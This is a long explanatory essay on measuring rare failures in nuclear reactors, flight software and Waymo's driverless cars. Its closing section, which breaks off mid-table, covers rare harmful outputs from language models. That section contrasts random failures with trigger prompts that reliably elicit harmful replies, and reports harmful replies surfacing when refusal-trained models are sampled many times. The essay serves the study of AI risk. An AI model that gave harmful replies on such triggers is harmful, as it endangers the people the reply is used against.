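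The record of six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years suggests that a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year is too low for the world's reactors as a group, but the evidence against the calculations is much weaker than the count of six implies. If every reactor had that frequency, the expected number of accidents would be 0.77, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000. But three of the six happened at Fukushima and had one cause, so this calculation repeats the mistake of treating related failures as independent. If Fukushima counts once, the chance of four or more accidents is about 1 in 125. If Fermi 1, an early experimental reactor in Michigan, is also excluded, the chance of three or more is about 1 in 23.

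The US record alone provides very little evidence about whether the calculated average is correct. At that average, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%, so Three Mile Island is compatible with it. The NRC's statistical range for US plants is 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year.

The NRC replies that these statistics mix different reactors and different periods. Soviet reactors like Chernobyl's provide little evidence about American ones, and a plant on a tsunami coast faces hazards that an inland plant does not. Even among US boiling water reactors, the calculated frequencies differ by a factor of about 20. Owners have also improved their plants since Three Mile Island. The estimated accident rate for the whole US fleet fell from about 1 in 100 per year in the mid-1990s to about 1 in 200. The NRC attributes part of that fall to better modelling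 rather than safer plants.

This is a good reason not to use the world average for a particular plant today, but it does not confirm the calculations. Analysts who exclude an accident because engineers have since fixed its cause also exclude evidence of how often earlier analyses missed something important. Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted in 1978 that PRA could give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The NRC acknowledges that a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

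The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that PRAs assume that ageing causes no damage and that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, although the Yankee Rowe plant had to close because of brittle metal in its vessel. The NRC agrees that the usual uncertainty ranges leave out ageing, sabotage and errors in the models.

Overlooking a cause of core damage matters most where the calculated frequency is lowest. For new reactor designs, estimates of core damage frequency are as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. If analysts had missed a cause that damages the core once in 100,000 reactor-years, the true frequency would be about 250 times higher than the estimate. For an older plant with an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it would be a fifth higher.

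### Where one bad component matters less

In a system with good backups, a defective component has much less effect than a flaw in an engine disk. Suppose one of the two pumps has a hidden fault that makes it fail once in 10 demands instead of once in 1,000. That pump fails 100 times as often, but the pair fails only about three times as often as before, on roughly 1 demand in 7,000.

A third pump is worth having in this case. If it is sound, all three fail on about 1 demand in 20,000, almost the same rate as if none were defective. The third pump does not remove the causes of failure that the pumps share.

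The claim that a few defective parts determine the risk of a whole system therefore holds mainly for parts with weak backups or none. It also holds if the backups share the defect, as when all the pumps contain bearings from one bad batch. Otherwise, more reliable components add little once the backups are good. If engineers made the independent failures of both pumps ten times rarer, the pair would still fail about once in 20,000 demands. A wall that kept one flood or fire from reaching both pumps could make such failures rarer still.

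## Flight software failures too rare to test for

Unlike two pumps from the same manufacturer, which might share a flaw, two copies of a program share all their flaws. Airliners rely on software to move their control surfaces, so a software error could cause a catastrophic failure condition. Regulators limit the probability of such a condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and engineers have no practical way to measure whether a complex program meets that target before it enters service.

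### Faults that depend on the input

A failure rate is meaningful for software, even though software doesn't wear out. A fault in a program has been there since someone wrote or changed the code, and the program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the fault. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains that the inputs come from gusts, sensors and pilots, which nobody can predict exactly, so the failures also occur unpredictably.

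If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

which is close to Kpt when it is small. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. To fail at most once in a billion hours, it can fail on no more than 1 input in 3.6 × 10¹³.

A software failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs. Suppose a program fails whenever the aircraft crosses the equator. An airline that flies only within Europe would never have a failure, while one that flies from Singapore to Sydney would have one on every trip. A fault that depends on the date could affect a whole fleet on the same day. Inspectors also can't remove the faulty copies, as they could with cracked bolts, because every copy has the same fault.

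### How long a test would take

If a system fails once every 10⁹ hours on average, a test on one machine would take an average of about 114,000 years to produce a failure. Butler and Finelli use a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, and get the same 114,000 years for ten machines running in parallel. With 10,000 machines, the test would still take 114 years. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate, and a failure-free test long enough to satisfy the rule of three would take three times as long.

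Developers normally fix each fault they find. They can try to predict the final failure rate with a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the failures seen so far. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program at first failed on 98% of inputs, and after five corrections it failed on about 1 in 1,300.

If the same trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight. But the remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find than the last. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if we generously assume that the trend held far beyond the data.

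Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This does not contradict Butler and Finelli, who wrote about programs that run continuously and respond in real time.

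Faster computers have weakened the argument that testing would take too long. If 10,000 simulated flight computers each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would complete a billion simulated hours in about six weeks. But engineers would then have to trust the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts shift to the equipment that supplies the inputs and to the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether each output is correct. If the simulated flights never include the condition that triggers a fault, running more of them won't reveal the fault.

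### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini had already considered a related problem almost twenty years earlier. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they used Bayesian reasoning to estimate how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep working.

Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that before any testing every value of λ seems equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high values have become implausible, and the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). If the rate is λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all values of λ gives

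t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a program therefore has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without failure, but a 50% chance of running another 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free hours, or more than 11 years, its chance of running another billion without failure is about 1 in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that nobody changes the program, that testers notice every failure, and that future inputs resemble past ones. It also leaves out what the developers know about how they wrote the code, which is its most debatable simplification. An engineer could include that knowledge by treating the program as if it had run for an extra b hours without a failure. But for an even chance of surviving a billion hours, b and the t₀ hours of actual testing must add up to a billion. If the test lasted 100,000 hours, 99.99% of that billion would have to come from the engineer's prior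 belief.

Some later authors cite the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reply that they never set one. The reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and a reactor protection program of a few lines is very different from an air traffic control network.

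### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give.

Running several programs makes failure much rarer if the programs fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs run once a second, and each fails on one run in a million. At least two would fail together about 10⁻⁸ times per hour if their failures are independent, but the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour if they are not.

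*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

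The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. If unusual radar readings come every ten minutes, a million cases represent about 20 years of use. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two cases.

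Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Carefully separating the students could not prevent such mistakes, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

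Voting still helped. A single program failed on about 1 case in 1,400 on average, and groups of three failed on about 1 in 25,000. Given the programs' individual failure rates, groups of three would have failed on only about 1 in a million if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the improvement by a factor of nearly 40.

### The dispute over the experiment

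Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had not followed the method properly. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a process with rules to isolate the teams and requirements meant to make their programs differ. The critics called the 1986 programs casual classroom work. They also pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance was identical.

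Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They noted that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same difficult input. By their account, the UCLA study had not published a test of independence. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had co-written. It used a method close to UCLA's and found, as they had, that the programs did not fail independently.

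Knight and Leveson have the better case against independent failures, since both experiments that tested for independence rejected it. The critics could still be right that stricter methods reduce shared failures. The 1986 experiment used short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other problems.

Better experiments could not show whether programs fail independently at the failure rates aviation needs. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and have a shared failure once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably record no shared failure. Engineers might then assume independence and calculate a shared failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

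A second program can be useful even if nobody can calculate the benefit. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could land without it. A railway in Gothenburg used two programs for its signals and turned the lights red if the programs' outputs differed. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, but an aircraft's main flight controls have none.

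Language models have revived interest in the idea. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that programs have become so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. Versions written by the same model could share errors, just as the students' versions shared mistakes in geometry.

### Rigour instead of a failure rate

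Because engineers can't measure such low failure rates, regulators rely on development assurance for flight software. The main standard, DO-178C, assigns each program a level based on the worst failure condition an error in it could cause.

| Level | Worst failure condition | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As for B, and each condition in a decision must change the outcome by itself |
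| B | Hazardous | As for C, and every decision must go each way |
| C | Major | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | No such requirement |
| E | No safety effect | The standard's requirements do not apply |

Developers must also trace the code back to its requirements, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks. The standard does not assign a failure rate even to a program that meets every Level A requirement, and it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the number of defects found. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

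Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach under an earlier version, DO-178B. They argued that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and, because nobody could prove that software achieved it, accepted insufficient evidence. Good practice makes faults less likely, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones cause failures less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini admit that some people called their summary a caricature.

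They make a similar complaint about IEC 61508, which recommends stricter practices at each higher safety integrity level (SIL), because its users still had not agreed on what failure rate those practices achieve. Meanwhile, some targets had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, but a later British reactor design called for 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times stricter than the strictest end of SIL 4.

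Anyone who claims that one set of practices is safer than another is making a claim about how often accidents will happen, even without stating a number. Littlewood and Strigini reject some engineers' view that a design fault has no meaningful probability and that demanding a number only encourages self-deception. They also reject others' view that regulators were right not to require a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can provide one.

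### Evidence from service, proof and doubt

The best evidence for the existing approach is its safety record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has crashed because its developers failed to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Developers relied mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, and used very little formal proof. The paper attributes accidents to wrong or incomplete requirements, as with MCAS.

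This record is good evidence that the industry knows how to turn requirements into code. It is weaker evidence about any new program, because it combines many programs of different ages and sizes. Passengers' safety also depends on the requirements being right, and setting them is the part of the process that has failed.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, so it avoids the long testing time that rare failures require. A program with no faults has a failure rate of zero however long it runs. Littlewood and Strigini therefore argue that careful development and proof are evidence for a *probability of perfection* rather than for a particular failure rate above zero.

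*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how Littlewood and Rushby used this idea to analyse a system with two different programs, either of which can prevent an accident. Suppose the first program is complex and fails on 1 demand in 10,000, a rate that testers can check. The second is simple enough that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance it contains any fault. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

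Multiplication is safer here than with N-version programming, where failures are related because a difficult input can make both programs fail. A difficult input can't change whether the second program contains a fault, because that is settled before any input arrives. The calculation pessimistically assumes that if the second program has a fault, it fails every time the first one does.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the weak point because engineers have little basis for estimating it. They don't systematically record how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false. An error in the specification could also make both programs fail, and a proof would not reveal it.

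*Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from the possibility that a safety claim is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of new airliner models of which 90% have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one in 100. Without further knowledge, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

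per flight, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the claim is false.

In practice, nobody knows how high the accident rate would be in the 10% case where the claim is wrong. The conservative method therefore assumes the rate that makes the estimated risk highest, given the flight record so far. Before any flights, that rate is an accident on every flight. After n safe flights, it falls to about 1 in n, because an aircraft with a much higher rate would almost certainly have crashed already. With 10% doubt, the upper limit on the risk is then roughly 10⁻⁷ + 0.04/n per flight. This limit is about 4 in a million after 10,000 safe flights, and about twice the original claim after 400,000.

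If the record were the only evidence and every accident rate had seemed equally likely at the start, the estimate after 10,000 flights would be about 1 in 10,000. The conservative method's estimate is 25 times lower because it also uses the 90% confidence in the claim. That confidence is a judgement, and if it were only 50%, the term that depends on the record would be about seven times larger.

Strigini also recommends a backup claim that holds even if the manufacturer's main argument is wrong. In the example, showing that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000 lowers the risk on the first flight from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. The backup claim matters little after about 10,000 safe flights, because by then the record makes a higher rate unlikely.

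Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. The method still requires a long record, and the first passengers fly before a new system has one. Regulators therefore have a reason to monitor new systems closely and to act on the first surprise.

### The Airbus A320 action of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring people on board. Airbus suspected that intense solar radiation had corrupted data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to fix about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, and Europe's aviation regulator made the fix compulsory. Mechanics reinstalled an earlier version of the software on most of the aircraft, but some older ones needed new hardware.

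If Airbus's explanation is right, the event combined a random physical disturbance with a design weakness. Radiation alters data in one computer at a time, like a random component failure. But the software's checks determine whether the altered data can move the elevators, and those checks are identical in every computer that runs the same version.

Testing is unlikely to reveal a flight software weakness triggered by corrupted data unless engineers deliberately corrupt the right data. If a fault appears once in 10 million flight hours, one test rig running continuously would take about 1,100 years, on average, to encounter it. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would encounter it nearly twice a year.

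The remedy also shows why a good service record is hard to apply to new software. A change can introduce a fault that no earlier version had, so engineers can count the old version's flight hours only if they can show that the change does not affect the relevant function.

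## Average crash rates and rare failures in self-driving cars

Most fatal car crashes kill one or two people, and each usually has its own cause, whereas an airliner crash can kill hundreds at once. When harm is the sum of many small, separate losses, it makes sense to reduce the average. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had covered half of those miles with a death rate 10% lower, about 1,600 fewer people would have died that year, even if the remaining crashes were unusual.

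### The case for early deployment

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a model of US road deaths to compare allowing driverless cars onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with delaying them until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions tested, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early deployment also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions.

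Early deployment does well because people can still buy the better cars once they exist, and it saves lives in the meantime. Waiting can save more lives only if early deployment leaves the roads with fewer or worse driverless cars later, for example because a shocking crash turns the public against them.

A crash can also look terrible and still be milder than the one a human driver would have had. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. The comparison is Waymo's own, but if it is roughly right, a human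 driver would have hurt this child more.

The main objection is that a lower average crash rate does not make everyone safer. Alcohol plays a part in about 41% of fatal US crashes. If drunk drivers cause all of those crashes but drive few of the total miles, sober drivers cause fatal crashes at roughly 59% of the average rate. A self-driving car with a fatal crash rate 10% below average would then cause fatal crashes about one and a half times as often as the sober driver it replaced. The total number of fatal crashes could still fall if enough drunk drivers switched, but some of the people killed would have lived if humans had kept driving.

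### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

A regulator who wanted to apply the 10% rule would first have to know the cars' death rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate that rate. By the rule of three, the fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile) to support a claim that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

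The distances are much shorter for less severe outcomes, because they happen more often.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
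| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is based on the number of deaths needed to estimate the rate to within 20%, which is about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles.

These results make the early policy hard to apply. By the method behind the last row, a fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show it from deaths, which would take the hundred cars more than 2,000 years. Regulators can't check that threshold before deployment, so they would have to rely on injuries, simulations and the developer's methods. A large improvement is far easier to detect. If driverless cars killed 80% fewer people per mile, 578 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that their death rate was lower than that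 of human drivers.

Developers can also combine mileage with their earlier confidence in the design, as in the Bayesian methods for flight software. But one researcher who works on such methods warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The ranges in the last column follow from the number of Waymo crashes, if we treat the human rates as exact.

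| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The range for serious injuries is wide because the estimate depends on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

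Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage records for the same counties, excluding freeways. Analysts weight the human rates towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also assume that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police.

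Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo can only count its own vehicles that crash, so comparing its rate with the national rate of crashes would make its fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

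Waymo's injury crash rate is still lower than the human rate under less favorable assumptions. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The human rate varies from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the choice of area could distort the comparison. But Waymo's overall rate would still be about 66% lower than the human rate in Phoenix.

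Another possible bias is that many cars on the road are old, while Waymo's are new. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that accounts for this. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than human drivers of cars of all ages.

There is also no sign that Waymo has shifted harm from people in cars to people outside them. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. They did worst in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had found no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash after 56.7 million miles. That is weak reassurance for rare types, because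 a small increase would not be statistically significant. Even in the newer data, 9 head-on crashes that set off airbags, against an expected 13, are very limited evidence of a reduction.

The data are therefore conclusive for injuries and airbag crashes on city streets in these places, and they make a large reduction in serious injuries very likely. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report, so the count of three may be too low. But even ten more would leave a reduction of about 78%.

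Waymo acknowledges that 271 million miles is too little driving to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers, who would have killed about three people over that distance at the US average rate. It does not report deaths separately. Its best evidence on deaths is indirect and comes from simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

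The comparison also leaves out freeways, and these cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts similarly point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In the first half of 2026, Waymo recalled software twice for faults on faster roads. One fault could make a car slow down and then drive into standing water, and the other could make it enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep going at speed.

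### Benchmarks that stop near 99.9%

In 2022, Alyssa Vance proposed an explanation for why self-driving cars had progressed so slowly while other uses of machine learning advanced quickly. Researchers judge models by their average score on a test set. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best models reach about 99.9%. Higher accuracy is hard to measure because the test set has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous. Even a perfect score would be evidence only that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000.

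Human drivers have about one fatal failure per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure per 10 billion decisions. Vance estimated that this was about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good machine-learning model, but stressed that the numbers were rough. She expected AI to reach this level eventually, with each extra nine of reliability requiring more engineering work.

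Waymo's record has since made part of this argument out of date. At 100 decisions per mile, its cars have made about 27 billion decisions and had three serious-injury crashes, or one per 9 billion decisions. Human drivers would have had one per 470 million. Vance used deaths, and no self-driving fleet has driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

The comparison also overstated the improvement needed, because an error on one image does not necessarily cause a crash. A car whose every decision was 99.9% reliable would make a mistake every ten miles, yet Waymo's cars travel about 1.5 million miles between injury crashes. If the car misreads a sign in one camera frame, it can read it again a fraction of a second later, other sensors may contradict the error, and most wrong decisions do no harm.

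Vance was right that average scores on a test set provide little information about rare failures. She also worried that engineers would build systems that are almost always safe but fail badly in unforeseen conditions. Waymo's trouble with school buses fits this description, though it has not led to a catastrophe.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must normally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 and stopped beside the bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, close to children who were getting off.

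NHTSA opened an investigation based on this single media report, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing elsewhere. NHTSA made better use of one report than FAA officials made of four in the MD-11 case.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. The change to one function had caused a harmful response in another, though no part had broken.

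Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, but they drove those miles on earlier versions of the software, so the new fault could not have shown up in them.

Engineers identified the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass stopped buses, and still decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

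The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by the time of the recall, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the update. But by late January the district's count had reached 23, and Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

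At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the human assistant gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

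In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had found came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

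Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September, when most cars had the faulty version, and the end of the update, then roughly 130 million more by the following June. If the rate per mile had not changed, almost nine in ten incidents would have happened after the fix. If only slightly more than half happened after it, the rate fell by about 85%. Encounters with school buses would measure exposure better than miles, since cars meet no school buses at night or during school holidays.

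Either way, NHTSA has good reason to ask whether the remedy Waymo reported for a specific defect was adequate, because a lower rate of the same violation does not show that it was.

### One fault in every car

Waymo says in its defence that its cars still handle school buses better than people do. In a statement to CBS News for *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer contrasted the company's record with the more than 10,000 violations a year that human drivers in Austin used to commit. That would be about 5,000 over half a school year, against Waymo's 23. The two rates would be equal if Waymo's cars made up about 1 in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If their share was smaller, they did worse than human drivers, but the raw totals aren't enough to tell.

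Human drivers and driverless cars could fail at the same average rate but differ in how their failures are spread over time. Suppose 3,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per day of passing a stopped bus. On a typical day about three will do it, and more than ten almost never will. Now suppose 3,000 driverless cars run the same software, which works perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when some unusual condition makes every car fail. The average is again three failures a day, but all 3,000 happen on the same day. This is the same problem as the common-cause failures that defeat backup systems in reactors.

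Waymo had a mild case of many cars failing at once in December 2025. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that its taxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure put out the traffic lights in San Francisco. Human drivers may also handle dark junctions badly, but they don't all respond in the same way.

A fault shared by a whole fleet is also easier to correct than the carelessness of individual human drivers, because one update can fix every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days. Driverless cars can therefore improve faster than human drivers, provided that someone notices the fault early and the update does not introduce a new one.

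Injuries per mile are the right measure for deciding whether driverless taxis should replace human drivers on city streets, because the injuries are separate events, are common enough to count, and matter equally no matter who is hurt. But this rate would barely change even if a fault in handling school buses killed someone. If a Waymo car had passed a stopped bus and killed a child, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%. Regulators need a separate limit on failures per encounter with a stopped school bus, and another for faults that could stop or misdirect the whole fleet at once.

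## Rare harmful outputs of language models at scale

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier et al., *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). Waymo's cars, by comparison, took years to drive 271 million miles. At ChatGPT's volume, a behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test can happen thousands of times a day.

Suppose a language model gives a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁶ per query. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour, but at ChatGPT's volume of 2.5 billion queries a day, it would happen about 2,500 times a day. If all 1,000 test queries went well, the rule of three would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow 7.5 million failures a day. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million queries without a failure.

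Whether 2,500 failures a day are tolerable depends on how harmful they are. The developer can reasonably treat rude remarks as a small average harm, but billions of good replies do not make up for one that helps somebody make a weapon.

### Random failures and hidden triggers

Two models can both fail on an average of one prompt (the text a user sends) in a million and still pose very different risks. Suppose one fails at random, so that every prompt has the same one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The other fails only on certain trigger prompts, which make up one in a million of all prompts, and it fails on those every time. The table gives the chance that a tester sees at least one failure, if all prompts are equally common.

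| Test | Model that fails at random | Model with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 times each | 63% | 0.1% |
| A million prompts, once each | 63% | 63% |
| The trigger prompt, once | 0.0001% | 100% |

Repeating the same 1,000 prompts can reveal random failures, but it almost never reveals the trigger. Testers need a wider range of prompts to find it.

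The difference between random and triggered failures matters most after release. If someone publishes a prompt that once produced a harmful reply and 10,000 people try it, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them will get a harmful reply if the model fails at random, whereas all 10,000 will if the prompt is a trigger. With triggers, as with faults in flight software, the failure rate depends on the mix of inputs, so if a trigger prompt becomes a thousand times as common, the failures it causes do too. The developer can block a trigger once somebody reports it, but blocking a prompt does not fix a failure that can follow any prompt.

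Real models fall between these extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. They first collected one reply per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next *token* (a word or part of a word). They then drew 10,000 replies per request with the usual random choice of tokens.

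| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
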